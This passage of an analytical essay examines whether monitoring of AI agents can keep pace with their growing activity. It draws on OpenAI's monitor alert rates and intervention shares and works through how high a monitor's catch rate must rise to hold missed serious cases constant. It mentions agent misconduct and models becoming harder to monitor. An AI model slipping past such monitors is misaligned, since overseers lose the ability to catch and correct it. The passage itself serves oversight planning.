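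Some evidence suggests that machines can take over most of the search for misconduct. OpenAI's monitor raised only about seven moderate alerts a day. If the alert rate stayed the same, eight times as much activity would produce fewer than 60 a day, which a small team could investigate. But people also spend time steering agents and judging the quality of their work, and over half of OpenAI's successful longer tasks still involved an intervention. No company has published how much of this steering and judging a machine could do reliably.

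Of the three quantities, the share that machines can review matters most, because only it could change enough to offset several years of fast growth. The growth rate determines how soon the problem arrives, and attention per agent can't fall very far before it amounts to no supervision.

Having machines do the reviewing limits people's workload but not the number of missed cases. If a monitor catches 90% of serious cases, and such cases grow in proportion to activity, eight times as much activity means eight times as many misses. To keep the number of misses constant, the monitor would have to catch 98.75% of serious cases after one year of the faster growth and about 99.8% after two, while the models may be getting harder to monitor.
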